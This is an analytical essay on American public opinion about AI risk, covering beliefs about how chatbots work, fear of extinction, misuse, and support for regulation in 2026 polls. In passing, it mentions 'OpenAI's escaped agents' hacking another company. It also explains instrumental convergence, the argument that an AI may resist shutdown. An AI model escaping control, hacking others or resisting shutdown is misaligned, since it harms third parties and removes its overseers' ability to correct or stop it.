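The same people answered the question about human survival, and 73% were concerned. Only 33% were more worried about autonomous agents, so at least 40% of adults were concerned about survival without choosing the agents. That is more than half of those concerned. For these people, the "threat to human survival" need not mean a machine that turns against humanity.

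People who doubt that AI is intelligent can still distrust the people who own it. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. The FrameWorks Institute had earlier found that people tend to blame the harms of technology on "bad actors" who deserve punishment, and pay less attention to the systems and industries behind them. A person who thinks this way can fear AI much as they fear guns, because of what people might do with it, without believing it is intelligent.

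The database belief can even make misuse more frightening. If a chatbot looked up exact answers in a database that included instructions for making a biological weapon, anyone who got past its restrictions would receive correct instructions. A person who thinks chatbots guess words might hope the instructions would be wrong.

However, misuse doesn't lead as naturally to human extinction as it does to fraud, surveillance or war. Some people who disagreed with the extinction statement cited misuse as an argument against it. One told Rethink Priorities that governments using the technology on their own people were a much greater danger than a rogue AI, and that the risk of extinction was overblown. Another called AI a tool that people could use for harm, but not for extinction.

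Quinnipiac's comparison was also about "harm to humanity", which could mean something much smaller than a threat to survival, and it made people choose between two dangers when many may fear both. The 52% therefore doesn't show how many people expect human misuse to end in catastrophe. But misuse is probably the explanation with the most direct support, because most people who expressed concern about survival did not choose autonomous agents as the greater worry.

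### When errors look like self-will

When chatbots produce nonsense, people explain it differently depending on what they know. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, asked 20 people to use ChatGPT 3.5 and experience its "nonsensical hallucinations" (meaningless and unpredictable replies to a request). The researchers then interviewed the participants about what had happened.

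Participants with a background in computer science or a lot of experience with language models saw the nonsensical replies as an error, while novices thought the model was producing them of its own accord. The replies also abruptly changed participants' impression of ChatGPT from soothing and polite to either an unfamiliar "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity.

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *How students (really) use ChatGPT* that a strange reply is less of a problem than the user having no way to make sense of it. Experienced users can blame a machine error and carry on, but novices don't have that explanation ready.

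The database belief could make a chatbot seem harmless while it works, but it might also leave people especially unprepared for strange failures, which could then seem sinister. Suppose a man thinks ChatGPT looks up its answers, and one day it answers a question about train times with a page of repeated, threatening-sounding phrases. A database can contain a wrong time, but it is hard to see why anyone would have stored that page as the answer. He may conclude that something else inside the program has taken over. Someone who knows that a model picks one likely word after another can more easily imagine a series of picks going wrong.

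Rapp and colleagues didn't test that step, and 20 interviews can't show how common such reactions are. The researchers arranged for participants to encounter the nonsense, which came from an early model. Feeling uneasy is also not the same as predicting that AI will end the human race.

Survey evidence suggests that fear of AI doesn't come mostly from inexperienced people misreading its errors. If it did, people who seldom use AI should be the most afraid, but in YouGov's April 2023 survey, frequent users of AI tools were much more likely than non-users to be concerned about AI ending humanity. People who have never used a chatbot can't have been frightened by their own experience of its mistakes, though they may have read about other people's.

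Ordinary failures don't seem to drive people away either, provided the chatbot responds well. Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages between 36 undergraduates and ChatGPT over more than a year. Of everything they measured, apologies from ChatGPT best predicted that a student would use it more the following week. Frustration and repeatedly rewording requests predicted that students would stop. The study measured use rather than fear, but the students seem to have treated ChatGPT's failures as a nuisance to sort out. Misread errors probably contribute to some people's unease, but are unlikely to account for most of the 73%.

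### Does a simple mechanism rule out a catastrophe?

Experts disagree enormously about the danger. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks it is effectively zero. Part of the dispute is whether someone can call AI a text predictor and also fear it without contradicting themselves.

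Some critics think that catastrophe talk is hype. They argue that a language model only reproduces statistical patterns in text, so it has no understanding or goals and can't outwit humanity or want to. In their view, companies that warn of a dangerous superintelligence are advertising, because the warning makes an ordinary product sound immensely powerful. About a quarter of respondents in Politico's September 2026 poll suspected AI leaders of the same motive.

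The usual reply is that a simple training goal doesn't limit what a system can learn to meet it. Suppose the training text contains the line "347 × 268 = 92,996" and a model has to predict the answer one digit at a time. If it gives each of the ten digits an equal chance, its penalty is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, per digit, and about 11.5 for all five. A model that can multiply can give every correct digit a probability near 100%, which brings the penalty close to zero. A model can't do this for larger numbers by memorising answers, because there are 810 billion ways to pair two six-digit numbers. Training a model to predict better therefore rewards learning to multiply.

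The example has a limit, because rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Experiments have to show how far prediction can take a model, and the results since 2023 have gone against the critics. Systems built on next-word prediction have proved famous conjectures and, in the case of OpenAI's escaped agents, hacked another company.

A text predictor can also act when the software around it carries out its commands and feeds back the results. Lin points out that this loop can control a series of decisions even though the model only predicts the next token at each step. The hacking agents worked this way.

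Critics have a better argument if they concede that AI can be capable but deny that it has motives. Lin also separates competence from agency, and a system could be very good at tasks without wanting anything. People who worry about catastrophe usually answer with instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. An AI told to run a factory can't do that if someone turns it off, so it may resist shutdown even if it doesn't fear death.

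In Field's survey, about half of the experts (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument for this claim, and the least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas. That doesn't prove the argument right, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their concern may explain their knowledge.

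The charge of hype is a weaker argument about whether the danger is real. Companies benefit from sounding powerful, which is a good reason to discount their warnings but doesn't show that the warnings are false. The charge also applies much less to critics with nothing to sell.

### Which combinations contradict each other

Whether a person is being inconsistent depends on exactly which beliefs they combine. Some common combinations are:

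| Belief about how AI works or what it can do | Belief about danger | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Today's chatbots look up stored answers | A different kind of AI could threaten humanity later | No |
| Chatbots predict words and understand nothing | People could use AI to cause a disaster | No |
| AI has no feelings or intentions | An AI that controls vital equipment could cause a disaster by mistake | No |
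| AI will never do more than retrieve stored text | AI will outwit humanity and take control | Yes |
| AI will never match people at any kind of thinking | Superintelligent machines will escape human control | Yes |

The contradictions all involve a claim about what AI will *never* do. People can say that current AI is simple without making such a claim, so the 66% and the 73% don't by themselves show a contradiction.

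Two beliefs can also be logically compatible even if one makes the other less likely. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will build superhuman AI this century. She puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25% if they do and at 1% if they don't, because people could still misuse weaker systems. Her overall estimate is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.01, or 5.8%. If she then decides that AI is only autocomplete and lowers the 20% to 4%, her estimate should fall to 0.04 × 0.25 + 0.96 × 0.01, or about 2%.

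Believing that AI is only autocomplete should make her less worried, but it gives her no reason to stop worrying. A 2% chance of catastrophe is still high enough for her to tell a pollster that she is very concerned. She would be inconsistent if she lowered her opinion of AI's prospects but left her estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 5.8%. To detect that inconsistency in the public, researchers would have to ask the same people for both probabilities, then ask again after they had learned something new about how AI works.

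## How the beliefs affect support for regulation

Most Americans want tighter control of AI, so neither the belief that chatbots only look things up nor the fear of extinction can neatly divide supporters of regulation from opponents. The first might still lead people to see little reason to regulate AI, and the second might lead people to want governments to ban the most powerful systems.

### How much regulation people want

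In its September 2026 survey, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 91% of American adults thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. It also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it.

Respondents then chose which of four options for American AI companies came closest to their view. Among respondents, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A CBS News poll published that month likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

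Other pollsters have asked about regulation in quite different ways:

- A Fox News poll, reported by Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.
- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey from February and March 2026 that asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.
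- Rutgers asked in summer 2026 whether people wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks or minimal regulation to promote innovation.
- In the 2023 AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues asked whether people supported banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans.
- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters from late September 2026. Bryson Gillette, the public affairs firm behind the survey, asked about companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything.

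| Position | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI are important | Quinnipiac University Poll | 91% |
| Require independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Quinnipiac University Poll | 86% |
| Develop AI carefully rather than race other countries | Balara | 8 in 10 |
| Slow or stop work on powerful AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | 77% |
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 65% |
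| Ban smarter-than-human AI | Anthis and colleagues | 63% |
| Regulate AI strictly, not minimally | Rutgers | 59% |
| Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | Mousicos | 58% |
| Stop work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University Poll | 30% |

Support generally falls as the measure becomes stricter. But 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in the 2023 AIMS survey, while only 30% chose to stop development in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll. AIMS respondents were asked about the ban on its own, whereas Quinnipiac's could also choose "slow down", which many people who would accept a ban may have preferred. A person could also support the AIMS ban and still want work on other powerful systems to continue.

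Offering a middle answer also affects how much support a poll finds. In March 2026, 74% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The Annenberg figure from about the same time was 65%, probably because 26% chose "about the right amount", an answer that Quinnipiac's yes-or-no question didn't offer.

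The AIMS survey asked people to agree or disagree with statements, so acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree regardless of content, may have inflated support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.90 with supporting government regulation that slows AI and 3.40 with opposing it. If everyone had answered consistently, the two averages would add up to 8. They add up to 8.30, so acquiescence bias seems to have raised each by about 0.15. Subtracting that leaves support at 4.75, still well above the midpoint of 4.

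Support for regulating AI extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, which found strong support in all seven countries. The researchers also asked participants to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. These varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

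Proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. These figures slightly understate the preference for safety if some pairs contained two proposals with the same goal. If half of them did, safety won about 62% of the other pairs, because 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 62% = 56%. Either way, the preference is much less lopsided than Quinnipiac's 86% to 9%, partly because participants were choosing between two forms of regulation rather than between regulation and none.

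### Perceived risk and trust

Bullock and colleagues used the AIMS survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023 to examine who supports regulation. They gave each person two scores from 1 to 7 by averaging answers to several questions. The first score measured support for slowing AI down through public campaigns or government regulation, and the second measured support for banning smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

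The researchers then estimated how each score varied with perceived risk and three kinds of trust, holding constant the other factors and personal traits such as age, income and political views. In the table, a coefficient of 0.5 means people one standard deviation higher on a factor scored half a standard deviation higher on support.

| Factor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
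| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for bans. People who scored 1.6 points higher on perceived risk typically scored almost a point higher on support for bans. With perceived risk added, the model accounted for 46% of the variation in that support, up from 20%.

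However, the measure of perceived risk combined four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. Average agreement was lowest for extinction (3.86) and highest for harm to future generations (5.07). The coefficient therefore doesn't show how much support comes from fear of catastrophe and how much from fear of losing a job or being spied on.

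The result for trust in government is hard to interpret because two of the three questions behind it asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so it partly reflects whether people think regulation could work. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust itself, the coefficients fell to 0.08. Without adjustment for other factors, people who trusted government on AI were less likely to support slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28), because they also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems. The coefficient is positive only in comparisons between people who trust those companies and systems to a similar degree.

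Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation. Trust in government and in technology companies made no significant difference.

Neither study shows that seeing AI as risky makes people support regulation. Someone who dislikes AI for any reason may both call it harmful and want to ban it, and someone who already favours a ban may look for dangers to justify it. Bullock and colleagues also warn that a survey with many questions about AI risks and safety may have steered people's answers. To test this, researchers would need to change how risky AI seems to a randomly chosen group and then measure that group's support for regulation.

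*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a network model of how attitudes towards AI in the European Union depend on each other. It found that people's support for legal requirements depended mainly on whether they thought current EU rules were adequate. These two views are nearly the same, since anyone who thinks the rules are too weak will probably want stronger ones. But the finding suggests that people form an opinion about the rules themselves rather than simply following a party.

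### Users and optimists also want rules

Many people want more regulation even if they don't expect AI to do more harm than good. In the Annenberg survey from early 2026, 83% of those who expected AI's impact on the United States to be very negative said the government had done too little. So did 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. The last group was only about 7% of the sample, so its figure could easily be off by 10 points or more.

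Using AI doesn't make people much less interested in regulation either. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated the survey in June and July 2026, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 70% of light users and 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Chance could explain the difference. Rutgers found that 48% of daily AI users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all Americans.

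People can enjoy using AI and still want it regulated. Those who use it at work or for medical questions may even benefit more from rules, because they have more to lose when it goes wrong.

### Whether a simple picture of AI weakens support

None of these surveys breaks down support for regulation by how people think a chatbot produces its answers, so they can't show directly whether people who choose "database" want weaker rules than those who choose "guesses the next word". The Searchlight Institute's 2025 dataset may allow part of that comparison, if its attitude questions cover regulation.

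Poll totals can still set a limit on how much the belief could matter. Only 14% of Americans opposed Quinnipiac's safety standards or gave no opinion. Even if all of them were among the 45% who told the Searchlight Institute that chatbots look up answers in a database, about 69% of that group (31 of the 45 points) would support the standards. If all 14% were among the 28% who said chatbots guess the next word, half of that group would.

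These are the worst cases, and the real figures are probably much closer to 86% in both groups. The calculation is approximate because it again combines two separate polls. It is also less informative about stricter measures, because far more of one group could oppose a policy with 58% support.

Support for a ban doesn't depend on thinking that today's AI is sentient. In 2023, 63% of Americans supported banning smarter-than-human AI, while 19% said that some existing AI was sentient. If the two AIMS samples held similar views, at least 44% supported the ban without believing that AI was already sentient.

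The experiments with Corion, the fictional AI assistant, allow a rough estimate of how much seeing AI as simpler might weaken support. In the first experiment, reading about a passive assistant instead of an autonomous one lowered perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations, the largest effect of autonomy. If the coefficient of 0.59 were entirely causal, that would lower support for bans by 0.28 × 0.59, or about 0.17 standard deviations. This is roughly 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, which would reduce average support only from 4.7 to 4.4.

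This estimate depends on a generous assumption about causes and an experiment about a fictional assistant, so it only suggests the likely size of the effect. Learning how a real chatbot works might not lower perceived harm at all.

Lundgren and Tallberg found more support for regulation among people who knew more about AI. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, people who knew more about what AI can do were also much more likely to accept extinction as a good reason not to build superhuman AI. If thinking of AI as simple usually reflects a lack of knowledge, these results suggest that people who think this way may support strict rules somewhat less. But the belief doesn't always reflect a lack of knowledge, because a person can know exactly how next-word prediction works and still dismiss AI.

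People can want strict rules for AI without understanding it. Rutgers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and they got 48% right on average, about what they would get by guessing if they had only two choices. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Rutgers doesn't compare the scores of people who want strict regulation with those of people who want minimal regulation.

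### Privacy, jobs and human control

Even if deflationary beliefs don't reduce support for regulation, they might change what people want it to cover. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a database might worry that its information is wrong or that it stores their messages. They would probably worry less about a runaway superintelligence.

The public as a whole seems to want protection from both kinds of danger. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, so at least about 60% of adults must have given both answers.

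Americans also have reasons to want regulation that don't involve catastrophe. In the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on jobs and 51% on the accuracy of news and online information. The figure for privacy was almost the same among people who never used AI (68%) as among heavy users (69%).

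In CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, people who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want it restricted. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people preferred safety to innovation by similar margins whether the proposals concerned AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. People can worry that a faulty program will lead the police to arrest the wrong person without believing in superintelligence.

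This variety may be why support for general rules is so broad. A worker who fears losing a job, a parent who distrusts chatbots and a person who expects extinction can all support safety standards, although they would probably disagree about what the standards should contain. Their beliefs about how AI works could matter more when those details are decided. Someone who thinks chatbots copy answers from a database may see a law requiring accurate answers as straightforward, while someone who knows that chatbots generate each reply may think it much harder to enforce.

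In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people to read a plain explanation of next-word prediction, a dismissive one that calls AI mere autocomplete, or nothing. They would then ask about support for several policies, such as a ban on superintelligence, privacy rules and help for displaced workers. They would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support for a ban from 63% to 58%. The video experiments by Chen and colleagues were much smaller and didn't focus on policy.

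### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns

Some critics worry that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. If this were true, a public that fears extinction might neglect the rules needed to prevent such harm.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read either no headlines or five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

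Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read the headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points.

One exception came from the second experiment, where people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Across all groups in that experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

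The researchers also measured support for AI policies in the second experiment, but the article focuses on how people judged the risks, so it doesn't settle whether frightening headlines make people want stricter laws. Reading five headlines raised perceived risk by about a quarter of a point, which suggests that they would change support only slightly, though years of such headlines might do more. Participants answered just after reading, and some effects of this kind fade.

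Catastrophe warnings could also distract legislators, who have limited time, and foundations, which have limited money. Attention to extinction could then displace work on bias even if voters still care about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in a review of the debate, noting that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers some of these effects and finds the charge of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. However, that attention might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

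### How support holds up against costs

People can easily support safety when they give up nothing for it. Quinnipiac's question about standards did mention slower AI development, but people may not see this as much of a sacrifice. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said about right and 8% said too slow, so most people would apparently welcome a slowdown.

Competition with China is a more serious test of support for regulation, because opponents often argue that strict rules would let China win. When Fox News's pollsters put this choice to voters in December 2025, 8 in 10 still preferred careful development. Ortutay and Sanders also report that slightly fewer than half of adults considered competing with China a highly important goal for government AI policy, compared with 8 in 10 for human control.

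Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, asked about costs more thoroughly in a survey of 2,036 people from 29 January to 4 February 2026. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, participants first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI. They then considered the same principles with costs stated, such as liability for companies or expense for taxpayers, and finally chose between competing positions.

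Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to give up control. This matters for preventing catastrophe because a ban on superintelligence in one country would do little good if companies could build it in another. Lundgren and Tallberg similarly found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international ones.

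Other goals kept more of their support when Fathom stated the downsides. Child safety, corporate accountability and standards that outsiders can verify remained priorities across party lines. Nine in ten participants said it was important to verify that AI products for children are safe before children use them.

Fathom's participants seem to have been unusually friendly towards AI. In the survey, 40% said they were excited about it, 23% said they were concerned and 35% said they felt both. A sample with more worried people might have been more willing to give up some American control. But even these participants wanted guardrails, which fits the finding that people who expect AI to do good often also want more regulation.

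### AI in the 2026 midterms

Before the congressional elections of November 2026, polls gave candidates good reason to support regulation. In a Fox News poll in May, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a poll in which 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large. But Public Citizen is an advocacy group that favours regulation, and voters in a real election weigh many other issues.

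AI became an issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that people blame on data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026). A voter can have these everyday concerns without expecting AI to become much more powerful.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to the AI policy publication Transformer (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026). It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that support AI safety did well.

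A popular policy doesn't change many votes if people see little difference between the parties on it. A month before the election, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, although 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on the issue. In the Annenberg survey in early 2026, 24% of respondents said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, the highest share for any of the eight issues they were asked about.

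Voters have acted more decisively on data centres, which they can see and which may affect their bills. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg surveys of 2026, an increase far too large to be due to chance. On 2 June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban, and it is believed to be the first city to do so through a ballot initiative, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. However, people can oppose a noisy building nearby without supporting safety tests on AI models.

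### Is the support shallow?

The election result gives sceptics a reason to call public support for AI regulation broad but weak. People tell pollsters they support safety, but only 6% of voters in The Argument's survey named AI as one of their top two issues. Support for cooperation with other countries falls when cooperation requires giving something up, and people who agree that AI needs rules may not agree on any specific law.

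Many people also doubt that regulation would work. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that had changed little since 2023. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, majorities across age groups and education levels had similar doubts. People who expect the government to fail have less reason to support a politician who tries to regulate AI.

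But people can doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and still want it to act. In separate Fox News polls in 2026, 77% of voters called AI regulation urgent and 63% lacked confidence in the government's ability to do it. If opinion changed little between the two polls, at least 40% of voters held both views. They may want regulation because they think the government has done a poor job so far.

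People can sincerely support a policy and still give the issue low priority. Few people name food safety as the most important issue facing the country, yet most would be angry if the government stopped inspecting meat. Support for regulating AI could similarly have little influence on elections until something goes badly wrong.

If people were making up their answers on the spot, the same person would often answer differently a few months later. The Annenberg surveys of 2026 tested this by interviewing 1,241 people twice. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.66 for how often they used AI. People should know how often they use AI, so the similar correlation for expected impact suggests they weren't making up those answers, though their use may have changed between interviews. Annenberg doesn't give a correlation for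 the question about regulation, but the share who said the government had done too little rose only from 65% to 68%.

Party politics is a harder test, because people with weak opinions tend to follow their party. Rutgers found that by August 2026 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI to act in the public interest, by 56% to 44%, a reversal of the gap in late 2024. Yet 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, not far below the 62% of Democrats who did. In the Annenberg surveys, 53% of Republicans said in early 2026 that the government had done too little, and 58% said so in the summer.

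Republicans continued to favour regulation even as they became more confident in AI and their president opposed strict rules. These surveys predate September, when warnings from AI companies made regulation a more prominent political dispute. If Republican support falls as that dispute continues, the sceptics will have a stronger case.
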